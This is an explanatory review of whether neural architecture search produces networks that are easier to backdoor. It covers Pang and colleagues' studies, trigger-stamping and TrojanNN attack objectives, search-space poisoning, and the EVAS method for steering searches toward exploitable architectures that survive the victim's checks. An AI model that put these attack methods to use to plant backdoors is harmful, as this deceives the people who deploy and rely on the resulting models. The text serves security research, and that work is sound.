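# Backdoor-prone architectures from neural architecture search and AutoML

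## Architecture search, backdoors and where they meet

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a program, rather than an engineer, to choose the layout of a neural network. It is one part of automated machine learning (AutoML), which automates the steps from raw data to a working model. A model with a backdoor works normally until an input carries a particular change, called the trigger, and then gives an answer that an attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by corrupting a network's training data or its learned numbers, but since 2021 a few researchers have asked whether the layout matters too. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared layouts found by search with layouts designed by people, and found that the searched ones tended to be easier to attack in several ways, including through backdoors. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues,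 2022), by some of the same researchers, used search as part of an attack, deliberately looking for vulnerable layouts. Nearly all the direct evidence on the subject, including both of these studies, comes from small image datasets.

### Architecture and weights

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of operations. A common one is the convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers across an image and picks out local patterns such as edges. The architecture is the choice of operations and how they connect. The weights are the numbers inside the operations, and training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on example data.

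An architecture fits in a short file of code and contains no data, so one person can publish it and thousands of others can train it, each with their own images and random starting weights. Retraining from scratch removes anything an attacker hid in the old weights but doesn't change the architecture, so a weakness in the architecture would reach everyone who adopted it.

### The parts of a search

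White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, give the basic problem as a pair of nested optimisations:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand side defines $w^*(a)$ as the weights obtained by training architecture $a$. The left-hand side selects, from the set of permitted architectures $\mathcal{A}$, the one whose trained network has the lowest loss on validation data, which are examples held back from training. Some versions add limits on memory or speed, but the formula does not include resistance to attack.

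Researchers usually divide a NAS method into a search space (the architectures it may choose from), a search strategy (how it moves among them) and a performance estimation strategy (how it scores each one without training it in full).

Most popular search spaces rest on a cell, a small graph of operations that the program copies many times to form the whole network. A convenient example comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NATS-Bench*. Their cell has four nodes, and every node receives a connection from each node before it, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 connections. Each connection carries one of five operations:

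- zeroize, which cuts the connection
- skip connection, which passes the data through unchanged
- 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value by the mean of its neighbourhood

Each node sums its inputs. Five options on six connections give 5^6 = 15,625 candidate cells. Some of these are duplicates in practice, because a node's inputs don't matter if zeroize cuts it off from the output. Dong and colleagues put the number of unique architectures at about 6,500. The six choices define one cell, which is repeated fifteen times. The rest of the network is fixed, with three stages of five cells that have 16, 32 and then 64 channels (parallel feature maps).

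This space has only 15,625 cells, while White and colleagues put the NASNet space, the first modern cell-based one, at 10^35 architectures. Because it is so small, Dong and colleagues could train every candidate on three image datasets and publish the results, so other researchers can look up a score instead of computing it. The 2022 search for vulnerable layouts used the same space.

Early search strategies used trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a controller program proposes architectures and receives a reward for good ones. In evolution, the program keeps a pool of candidates and makes small changes to the best. In the NATS-Bench space, for example, one such change swaps the operation on a single connection. Both approaches worked but took a lot of computation. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) cite 2,000 GPU days for a leading reinforcement-learning search and 3,150 for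 an evolutionary one. A GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.

### How DARTS chooses an operation

Liu and colleagues cut the cost to a few GPU days by avoiding the either-or choice while the search runs. In DARTS (differentiable architecture search) every connection computes all the candidate operations at once and blends their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})} \; o(x)$$

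Here $x$ is the incoming data, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for operation $o$. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Because the shares vary smoothly, the program can improve them by gradient descent, the same method that trains ordinary weights.

Suppose that on one connection of the example cell the skip connection has a score of 1.0, the 3×3 convolution 0.8 and the other three operations 0. The softmax gives the skip connection 34% of the blend, the convolution 28% and the rest about 13% each. When the search ends, the program keeps the largest share and deletes the others. The convolution disappears although it was only six points behind. (The original DARTS works with a larger cell, and for each node it keeps the two strongest incoming connections, leaving zeroize out of the contest.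 The principle is the same.)

During the search, DARTS alternates between small changes to the scores to reduce the validation loss and small changes to the network's weights to reduce the training loss. Judging each change in the scores exactly would require training the network to completion, but DARTS approximates this with a single training step. After the search, Liu and colleagues discard the weights and retrain the chosen architecture from random ones. Their best cell reached 2.76% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes.

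### Scoring candidates early, or without training

Every practical search uses shortcuts, such as DARTS's single training step. Training thousands of candidates to completion requires too much computation, so the program evaluates them on partial evidence.

The simplest shortcut is to stop training early. How much this distorts the ranking depends on how early training stops. Dong and colleagues trained each cell for 12 epochs (passes through the training data), judged that too few to rank the architectures, and trained them all again for 200. Another shortcut is the supernet, one large network that contains every candidate, so that candidates share weights and need no separate training. It relies on the shared weights ranking candidates roughly as separate training would, and White and colleagues report evidence for and against this.

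The most extreme shortcut skips training and uses a zero-cost proxy to score an untrained network, often in under five seconds. In *InTrain*, for example, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) feed random inputs with random labels through an untrained network. They measure how many independent directions its internal signals spread over and how evenly the training signal reaches its weights, then multiply the two and call the result trainability. The term more often refers only to how quickly a network's loss falls early in training. Zero-cost proxies have a mixed record. White and colleagues note that counting a network's parameters is surprisingly competitive with the leading proxies, and that some proxies favour large models.

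A search that scores candidates before they finish training favours those that learn fast at the start, regardless of what other properties come with fast learning. In 2021, Pang and colleagues based their explanation of why searched networks are vulnerable on this bias.

### Where NAS is in use in 2025 and 2026

The cell searches above are used mainly for image classification. The most prominent recent use of architecture search is in language models, where developers look for a more efficient version of a model they already have. The main example is NVIDIA's Puzzle method, which prepares several alternative versions of each layer of a trained "parent" model and scores each by how well it preserves the parent's quality. It then solves an optimisation problem to choose one version per layer within limits on memory and speed. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two released reasoning models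 whose development began by applying Puzzle to Meta's Llama models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, used a repeated version of the procedure to shrink a model from 120.7 billion parameters to 75.3 billion. In certain layers, the parent model sent each piece of text through 22 specialised sub-networks. The search chose a separate number for each of those layers, from 4 to 18. The score is again an estimate. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), which covers the same method on an OpenAI open-weight model, reports that the search adds up scores obtained by replacing one block at a time and never runs a complete candidate.

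Researchers also still use the DARTS approach. *DASH* (2026) reports a differentiable search over a language model's attention layers that used 12.3 million tokens per run, compared with 200 billion for the search behind Jet-Nemotron, a comparable family of models. Smaller applications include *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025), which covers pathology image classification, and *Device-First Feedback* (2026), in which a language model writes network designs for phones and is trained further on designs selected using measurements from the phone.

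Language models have begun to supply the search space, the one part that people always supplied before. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model write a starting architecture and then divide it into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight alternatives. A conventional search then chose among the combinations, scoring each candidate after 30% of its planned training. The system beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks.

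None of this recent work tests for backdoors, and the results of the backdoor experiments do not directly apply to it. Those experiments study small image networks that the user trains, whereas models made with Puzzle inherit weights from a parent model and are released with their weights, so most users never train them from scratch.

### Backdoors and triggers

The usual backdoor experiment is on image classification. Pang and colleagues write the stamping of a trigger onto an image as

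$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was. Where it is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and values in between blend the two. A white 3×3 square in the corner of a 32×32 image is a mask with nine ones and 1,015 zeros. If $y$ is the correct label and $t$ the attacker's target class, a backdoored model $f$ gives $f(x) = y$ on the clean image and, with high probability, $f(\tilde{x}) = t$ on the stamped one.

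Each half of that definition has its own metric. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly; if it drops much, the victim will notice or choose another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the target class. An ASR needs a baseline because some test images may already belong to the target class. In a test set with ten equally common classes, a tenth of the images do, and unless the experimenter leaves them out, a model that classified every image correctly despite the trigger would still score 10%.

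A universal trigger is one fixed trigger that works on many inputs, like the white square. An attacker can apply it without any computation, but a defender who identifies it once can recognize it on every input. An input-aware trigger is different for each input. A second network, the trigger generator, takes an image and produces the change meant to push that image into the target class. The attacker trains the generator against a given model, which gives the attacker far more freedom in shaping the trigger than a fixed patch does.

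The most familiar way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds images stamped with a trigger and labeled as the target class to the training set, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker who controls training can instead adjust the weights directly to make the network classify clean images correctly and stamped images as the target class.

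### Three claims about an architecture

People who say that an architecture "has a backdoor" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Some architectures may be easier than others to backdoor by poisoning. The attacker still has to interfere with training, and the architecture only makes that interference more effective. An experimenter can show this by running the same attack on several architectures and comparing the attack success rate at similar clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues made such comparisons in 2021.

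An architecture may instead respond to triggers after clean training, even though nobody has tampered with the data or the weights. EVAS ("exploitable and vulnerable arch search"), a 2022 method, aims at this property. To test for it, the experimenter trains several architectures on clean data, trains a trigger generator against each and compares how often the generators succeed. The comparison is needed because attackers can also fool ordinary networks, by computing a small change to an image that causes the network to misclassify it. A generator that succeeds against one model may be doing only this.

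An architecture may contain a trigger detector, a component deliberately built in to recognise a trigger and change the output. Some researchers have designed such detectors by hand. The backdoor behaviour can then be traced to a specific component, and removing that component should remove the behaviour. A high attack success rate (ASR) alone does not establish that an architecture contains a trigger detector.

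An architecture that is easier to poison or more responsive to triggers than comparable ones is better described as "backdoor-prone", which leaves open whether it contains anything hidden. The 2022 paper does not clearly separate being prone to backdoors from containing one. Its abstract uses the term "inherent backdoors" and then gives shortcuts that recognise triggers as a possible explanation.

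### Who can influence the choice

Neural architecture search can produce a backdoor-prone architecture by accident, if the features that give an architecture a good early score also help an attacker. This risk applies to anyone who runs a standard search method, including customers of the AutoML services that Microsoft, Google and IBM sell.

A supplier can also publish such a design on purpose, as Pang and colleagues assume. Architecture search needs a lot of compute, so users get well-performing architectures from third parties, and the supplier doesn't have to access their data or training. But to exploit the design later, the attacker has to train a trigger generator that works on the victim's model and then feed that model altered inputs.

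The remaining possibility is that an attacker tampers with a search someone else runs. In search-space poisoning, for example, the attacker adds harmful operations to the set the search can choose from. The victim then selects the bad architecture, even if the search method is sound. In a system like that of Jeong and colleagues, a language model writes the operations and no engineer has to read them, so anyone who can influence the model's output could introduce harmful ones.

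## Why ordinary architecture search tends to pick networks that are easier to backdoor

Most of the evidence that ordinary searches favour backdoor-prone architectures comes from a 2021 study by Pang and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. The difference between searched and hand-designed networks seems real in the networks they tested, but it is small for backdoors. Their explanation is that the features behind quick early learning also help an attacker. This is plausible but much less well supported, and later work on other architectures only partly agrees with it.

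### The networks compared

The searched group had ten entries. Nine came from published methods: AmoebaNet (which uses evolution), NASNet, ENAS, DARTS and five later differentiable methods (DrNAS, PC-DARTS, PDARTS, SGAS and SNAS). The tenth, Random, draws architectures from the search space without scoring them. The search space resembled that of DARTS and had ten operations, including skip connections, pooling and several sizes of convolution. The hand-designed group had seven well-known image classifiers: ResNet, WideResNet, ResNeXt, BiT, DenseNet, DLA and VGG.

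Pang and colleagues trained every network for 600 epochs with the same settings on three datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet32 is a 60-class subset of the larger ImageNet collection, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Averaging their clean accuracy figures within each group gives:

| Group | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hand-designed networks | 96.4% | 79.2% | 69.6% |
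| Nine searched networks | 97.0% | 79.8% | 75.2% |
| Random | 96.7% | 78.6% | 72.2% |

The groups perform nearly equally well on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet32 the searched networks perform clearly better, which complicates any comparison there, because a network that learns its ordinary task well may also learn a backdoor well.

### The backdoor test

The attack was TrojanNN, in which the attacker takes a trained network, alters it and passes it on to the victim. The attacker begins by picking a few neurons (single units inside the network) near the output and adjusting the pixels of a small patch until the patch activates those neurons strongly. The attacker then retrains the network on clean and stamped images, so that it learns to connect the patch with the target class. Because the attacker fits the patch to the network, the attack is stronger than one that uses an arbitrary white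 square. Pang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R},\; \theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \, \ell(f_\theta(x + r), t) \,\big]$$

where $r$ is the trigger, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of permitted triggers, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\ell$ the loss on one image and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training data. The term with $y$ keeps clean images correctly classified, the term with $t$ pushes stamped images into the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

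The trigger in the main test was a partly transparent 3×3 patch, aimed at two neurons in the second-to-last layer. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% on most of the searched networks, and their clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. The attack seemed more effective against the searched networks on the other two datasets as well.

However, the hand-designed networks were also easy to backdoor. In Pang and colleagues' plots of this main test, the axes for attack success rate (ASR) all start at 90% or higher. The documentation for their code, the *autovul* package on PyPI, lists an expected CIFAR-10 gap of about 2 percentage points in ASR and about 1 point in lost accuracy, each plus or minus 1 point. An attacker who can retrain the victim's network will therefore almost always succeed, whether a person or a search algorithm designed it.

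When nearly every attack works, a test can't show much of a gap between networks, so harder versions are more informative. With a single target neuron, the searched networks had a larger lead in attack success rate. That lead shrank as the number of target neurons rose to four, while the difference in lost accuracy tended to grow. Pang and colleagues suggest that a trigger aimed at more neurons is stronger but reduces ordinary performance more, and that searched networks are better at fitting the clean and poisoned data together.

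Chance also matters with gaps this small. The instructions for reproducing the study, archived at secartifacts, recommend running the scripts three to five times to reduce randomness. The results support a modest difference between the groups but aren't precise enough to rank individual searched architectures.

### Why the random networks matter

Searched networks differ from hand-designed ones in ways unrelated to how the search scores candidates. For example, they use a different set of operations and repeat the same cell throughout. If either difference were enough to make a network vulnerable to backdoors, architectures drawn at random from the same search space should be just as vulnerable as the ones a search selects.

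Pang and colleagues' best evidence that selection matters is that most searched networks gave similar results in the backdoor test, while Random was the exception. They concluded that the higher vulnerability probably comes from particular properties of the architectures that searches select.

Random, the control, is only one of seventeen entries, and it is missing from the gradient variance measurements and the table of cell shapes, where it would have been most useful. The control therefore suggests that searches select something harmful, but it can't show whether that something is trainability. Random was also less accurate than the average searched network on all three datasets, so accuracy is another possible explanation.

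### Evasion and label poisoning

The gap between searched and hand-designed networks was larger for adversarial evasion, in which the attacker computes a misleading change to each image without altering the network. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks over 90% of the time when it targeted the network's second most likely class, and over 75% of the time when it targeted the least likely one. Success rates were about 10 percentage points higher, give or take 4, than for hand-designed networks. The gap narrowed as Pang and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images, because the success rates for both groups approached 100%.

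The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. In one test on 1,000 images, more than 300 fooled seven of the nine searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. Including more searched networks makes the comparison slightly unfair, but the difference is far too big for that to explain all of it. This suggests that the searched networks share a weakness.

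Label poisoning is a cruder attack that gives some training images random wrong labels. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels changed, accuracy fell 4 points more for searched networks than for hand-designed ones. (The PyPI page reports a smaller drop for searched networks, probably by mistake, since the published paper reports a larger drop and tries to explain it.) Searched networks were also easier to copy by querying them, and generally leaked more about which images were in their training data.

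These results make it less likely that the backdoor gap is a fluke, but they provide little evidence about its size because none of these attacks installs a trigger.

### From early scoring to easy attacks

Pang and colleagues argue that scoring candidate networks early in training, as DARTS does after a single step, favors networks that are easy to train. They also argue that these networks have two properties an attacker can use.

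One is a smooth loss. Training follows the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. A slope is a good guide only if it stays roughly the same over the length of a step. The standard way to express this is

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le L \, \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for any two settings of the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the slope can change, and a smaller $L$ means a smoother loss. Take a network with one weight and a loss of $a\theta^2/2$, whose slope is $a\theta$, so that $L = a$. With $a = 1$ and a step size of 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With $a = 10$ the same step size overshoots, and the weight ends up four times as far away on the other side.

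The other property is low gradient variance. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of images, and the estimate varies with the batch. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|_2^2 \,\big]$$

where $g$ is the estimated gradient. If it is low, most batches point in about the same direction and the network makes steady progress from the start.

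Attackers also use gradients. To compute an adversarial image, an attacker repeatedly follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, which works better if the gradient changes little during each step. Low variance and a smooth loss also help an attacker who can only query the network and must estimate the gradient from its outputs. In TrojanNN, the attacker uses gradients both to design the patch and to retrain the weights.

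Pang and colleagues only outline their argument about backdoors, leaving out the detailed analysis for lack of space. They describe a backdoor attack as a combination of evasion and poisoning, and say that weakness to both naturally leads to weakness to backdoors. But the two weaknesses don't necessarily occur together, since a network could react strongly to small changes in its input and still be slow to learn a new association during retraining.

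### How well the measurements support this

Pang and colleagues plotted the loss around the trained weights of two searched networks (DARTS and ENAS) and two hand-designed ones (ResNet and DenseNet) to show smoothness. The searched networks had flatter plots, and the researchers report similar results for other models. The plots cover a small part of each network because, according to PyPI, the researchers varied only the weights of the first convolutional layer, along two random directions.

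Unless the plots account for the size of the weights, they also can't fully distinguish a smoother network from one with larger weights. Many image networks rescale a layer's outputs to a standard range, so multiplying that layer's weights by ten doesn't change the network's behaviour. But a fixed-size change to the weights is then ten times smaller relative to them, which makes the plot look flatter.

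Before training, the searched networks had much lower gradient variance than the hand-designed ones. PyPI gives a difference of about 2.2 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of roughly 160. But raw variance depends on the size of the gradients as well as their consistency across batches. A network whose gradients are all ten times smaller has a hundred times less variance, even if they vary just as much between batches relative to their size.

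The timing doesn't fit the backdoor test very well either. The variance gap of two orders of magnitude applies to untrained networks, but TrojanNN starts from a trained one. During training, the variance of the searched networks rises while that of the hand-designed ones stays about the same. The initial gap may explain why a search prefers these architectures, but it does less to explain why they are easier to backdoor later.

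*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, gives some independent support for the idea that consistent gradients and early learning seem to go with backdoors. Wu and colleagues measured the ratio of the squared average gradient to its variance, which shows how consistent the gradients are regardless of their overall size. In a hand-designed network under data poisoning, this ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training. They think this is because the poisoned images all push towards one class while the clean images push towards many. The network also learned the poisoned images faster in most of their tests. However, this experiment compares images within one network rather than different architectures.

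The same benchmark gives a reason to be careful about relying on TrojanNN alone. Wu and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around the weights of backdoored networks. For TrojanNN, the loss was flatter on poisoned images than on clean ones. For several other attacks, including some whose triggers differ from image to image, it was very sharp on poisoned images. If a smooth loss helps only some backdoor attacks, an architecture vulnerable to TrojanNN may not be especially vulnerable to the others.

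### The two theorems

Pang and colleagues support their explanation with two theorems. The first links smoothness in the weights, which helps training, to smoothness in the input, which helps an attacker change an image. It states that if the loss satisfies the smoothness condition above with constant $L$, and the weight matrix of each layer is normalised, then

$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x')\| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}} \, \|x - x'\|$$

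where $n$ is the number of input values. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has $n = 3{,}072$, so the constant for the input would be about 55 times smaller than the one for the weights.

The published proof does not establish this. It treats a limit on how fast the gradient changes as a limit on how large the gradient is. It also contains a false inequality, which requires the absolute values of the entries in each row of the first layer's weight matrix $A$ to sum to at most $1/\sqrt{2}$. The proof normalises each row so that its entries sum to zero and their squares sum to one. A row with the entries $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ meets both conditions, but its absolute values sum to $\sqrt{2}$.

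A weaker link does hold for a fully connected first layer, where the same approach, done correctly, gives a constant of $L\|A\|^2$. Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch an input. Normalised rows make that factor at least 1, so the constant is never below $L$. Smoothness in the weights therefore puts some limit on roughness in the input, but without the extra factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The direct evidence for smoothness in the input is another set of loss plots, made around randomly selected images, in which the searched networks again look flatter.

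The second theorem, which Pang and colleagues take from earlier work on optimisation, concerns how closely a network fits its training data. After $T$ training steps with step sizes $\alpha_t$, the expected distance from the lowest loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\bar{t}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big] \le \frac{\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{t} \alpha_t^2}{\sum_{t} (2\alpha_t - L\alpha_t^2)}$$

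Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ the optimum, $\sigma^2$ a limit on the gradient variance and $\theta_{\bar{t}}$ the weights at a step picked at random, with probabilities that depend on the step sizes. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2}{T\alpha(2 - L\alpha)} + \frac{\sigma^2 \alpha}{2 - L\alpha}$$

The part that depends on the starting point shrinks as training goes on, but the part that depends on the variance remains. A smoother loss (smaller $L$) reduces both parts, and a lower variance reduces the second. Pang and colleagues infer that searched networks fit any training data more closely, including poisoned data.

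This theorem, as stated, is missing a condition. It holds if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the bound can fail. If training starts on a flat spot that isn't the minimum and there is no noise, the weights never move, so the error stays the same while the bound falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. Even for a convex loss, the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, so a smaller limit for one network doesn't prove that it learns faster than another.

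The theorems are therefore better read as stating the intuition than as supporting it, and the evidence for the explanation comes from the measurements.

### What the searched cells have in common

Pang and colleagues also looked for cell features associated with fast early learning. Earlier research had found that wide, shallow cells train faster than narrow, deep ones with the same number of nodes and connections, and that differentiable searches often give the skip connection the highest score. Designers introduced skip connections because they let gradients pass through a network with little distortion, which can also help an attacker who relies on gradients.

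Depth in the table below is the number of connections on the longest path through the cell. Width is the combined width of the intermediate nodes that connect to the cell's inputs, in multiples of a single node's width.

| Architecture | Depth | Width | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DARTS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DrNAS | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ENAS | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| NASNet | 2 | 5 | 1 |
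| PC-DARTS | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| PDARTS | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SGAS | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| SNAS | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The cells in the table vary a lot, although Pang and colleagues describe them as generally shallow and wide, with too many skip connections. DrNAS has a fairly deep, narrow cell with one skip connection, and SNAS has a shallow, wide cell with four. If cell shape were the main cause, these two should respond quite differently to an attack, but most of the searched networks gave similar results in the backdoor test.

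The table also leaves out Random and the hand-designed networks, so it can't show that searched cells are shallower or have more skip connections than the alternatives. The presence of skip connections alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because most of the hand-designed networks also use them heavily, and DenseNet connects all its layers with them.

All of this evidence is correlational, with one small exception. In a separate test, Pang and colleagues made the DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections, which lowered the backdoor's success rate.

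### Skip connections in other studies

Two later benchmarks compared hand-designed architectures with and without skip connections, and their results seem to disagree at first. Wu and colleagues tested five attacks on three networks. PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny have residual connections, which are skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, while VGG19-BN has none. VGG19-BN generally had the lowest ASR against three attacks that they class as dynamic, meaning the trigger varies with the image or is more complex than a fixed pattern.

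To find out why, Wu and colleagues fed each network equal numbers of clean and poisoned images and noted which images activated each neuron most strongly. They scored each layer by the highest share of poisoned images among any neuron's top images. These scores matched the success rates well. They were fairly stable in the two networks with residual connections, but varied in VGG19-BN and were sometimes very low, even in the later layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor signal as it moves through the network. They call this explanation preliminary, and it can't be more than that because the comparison covers only three networks, which differ in many other ways.

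In *SoK*, a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found that VGG was usually the least robust of four networks. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, varying the size, position and colour of the trigger and poisoning between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. The difference between VGG and the other networks was clearest at the lowest poisoning rate. As the rate increased, ResNet, which has skip connections, and GoogLeNet became about as vulnerable as VGG. AlexNet was the most robust.

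Neither VGG nor AlexNet has skip connections, yet one was the easiest of the four networks to backdoor and the other was the hardest. Abad and colleagues think capacity is a better explanation than skip connections, because VGG had the most neurons and so more room to store an extra pattern. They add that capacity cannot fully explain AlexNet's result, and they are unsure what does.

Their design also differs considerably from that of Pang and colleagues, because they started with networks already trained on other images and froze most of the layers. Their experiment therefore partly compared features the networks had already learned. AlexNet barely learned the backdoor this way, so they retrained more of its layers than they did for the other networks.

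Which architecture is more vulnerable seems to depend on the attack, and the type of trigger helps reconcile the two benchmarks. Most of the experiments by Abad and colleagues used BadNets, whose trigger was a plain square patch. Wu and colleagues also found BadNets especially effective on VGG19-BN. VGG did better than the networks with residual connections only against the dynamic attacks.

This weakens the 2021 study's case against skip connections, because TrojanNN uses a fixed patch and in that respect is closer to BadNets than to the dynamic attacks. Skip connections may still be a risk factor, but no one has shown that they explain the gap between searched and hand-designed networks.

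### Transformers and other recent comparisons

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. These studies test whether architecture affects backdoors at all, but they don't repeat the comparison between searched and hand-designed cells.

Transformers often need a stronger attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that a BadNets attack that poisoned 1% of the data failed on two small vision transformers, so the researchers raised the rate to 10%. In *IU* (2026), a nearly invisible trigger prepared with one convolutional network worked well on other convolutional networks but only partly on a transformer, where its attack success rate was 75.4% with 0.62% of the data poisoned.

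A strong enough attack can remove most of the difference. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes an attack whose success rate exceeded 99% on leading transformers when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and typically stayed above 90% with less knowledge. On a smaller scale, the gap between the groups in the TrojanNN tests also shrank as the attack got stronger. Architecture seems to matter most when attackers are limited, such as when they can poison only a few images.

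*SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, finds that their success is also closely tied to network type and dataset size, and that researchers have developed most of them for convolutional networks. An architecture that is slightly harder to backdoor could still be the worse choice if the available defences don't work on it.

In the most relevant recent study, *Checkerboard* (2026), the networks that learned the ordinary task better also tended to learn the backdoor more strongly. The study covers four convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The transformers learned both the task and the backdoor less well, possibly because 50,000 small images are too few for them.

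This suggests a simpler explanation for part of what Pang and colleagues found. Searched networks may be easier to backdoor because they learn better in general, not because of early scoring specifically. That would fit the ImageNet32 results, where the searched networks were on average more than 5 points more accurate than the hand-designed ones and Random fell in between. It fits the CIFAR-10 results less well, since the accuracy gap there was about half a point, though the backdoor gap was small too. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks with equal final accuracy but different early learning speeds, using several kinds of backdoor attack.

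## How a search can be steered toward exploitable architectures

A search returns whichever architecture scores best, so anyone who controls the score can control which architecture is chosen. EVAS, the 2022 method for finding vulnerable architectures, replaces the usual estimate of accuracy with an estimate of how easily an attacker could learn to fool the finished network. The fullest account is *The Dark Side of AutoML* by Pang, Li and colleagues, the version of the 2022 paper that appeared at ICLR 2023. Computing the score requires no training, so the search takes little compute. The score seems to work in the one small search space where they tried it, but similar scores for predicting accuracy have done much worse in other spaces.

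### What the attacker supplies

The attacker runs the search, publishes the winning architecture and waits for someone to adopt it. The victim trains it on clean data from random starting weights, and may check both the data and the trained model for backdoors. These checks are designed to find tampering, but the attacker hasn't tampered with either. Once the model is in use, the attacker feeds it images that a trigger generator has altered.

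Pang and colleagues use input-aware triggers, which are more flexible and harder to detect than universal ones. Their generator has two networks, one producing the mask and the other the pattern in the stamping formula. Each network shrinks the image through three blocks of convolutions and then expands it. Each has about 720,000 weights, based on the layer sizes they list, whereas a fixed 3×3 colour patch has only 27 adjustable values.

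The attacker also needs a model to train the generator against. In the experiments, the attacker trains a copy of the architecture on the victim's dataset and fits the generator to that copy. By default, the victim then uses the same trained copy. In other tests, the victim trains the copy a little further or starts again from new random weights. Only the test with new weights matches the scenario in which the attacker supplies just an architecture, and the attack is less successful in that test.

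### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $\alpha$ be the architecture, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $\vartheta$ the weights of the trigger generator $g$. The victim's training sets the classifier's weights to

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \ell(f_\alpha(x;\theta), y)$$

and the attacker wants an architecture and a generator that make the following loss small:

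$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\alpha, \vartheta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\alpha) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha, \vartheta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \ell\big(f_\alpha(x;\theta_\alpha),\, y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha, \vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \ell\big(f_\alpha(\tilde{x};\theta_\alpha),\, t\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x} = g(x;\vartheta)$ is the altered image. As in the TrojanNN objective, the clean part penalises mistakes on unaltered images, and the trigger part penalises classifying altered images as anything other than the target class $t$.

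In TrojanNN the attacker chooses the classifier's weights, whereas in EVAS the victim's ordinary training sets them and the attacker controls only $\alpha$ and $\vartheta$. The generator therefore has no effect on the clean part, which matters only when the attacker chooses between architectures.

Pang and colleagues call an architecture exploitable if some generator brings the loss below a threshold. They don't set a value for the threshold, so in practice exploitability is a matter of degree.

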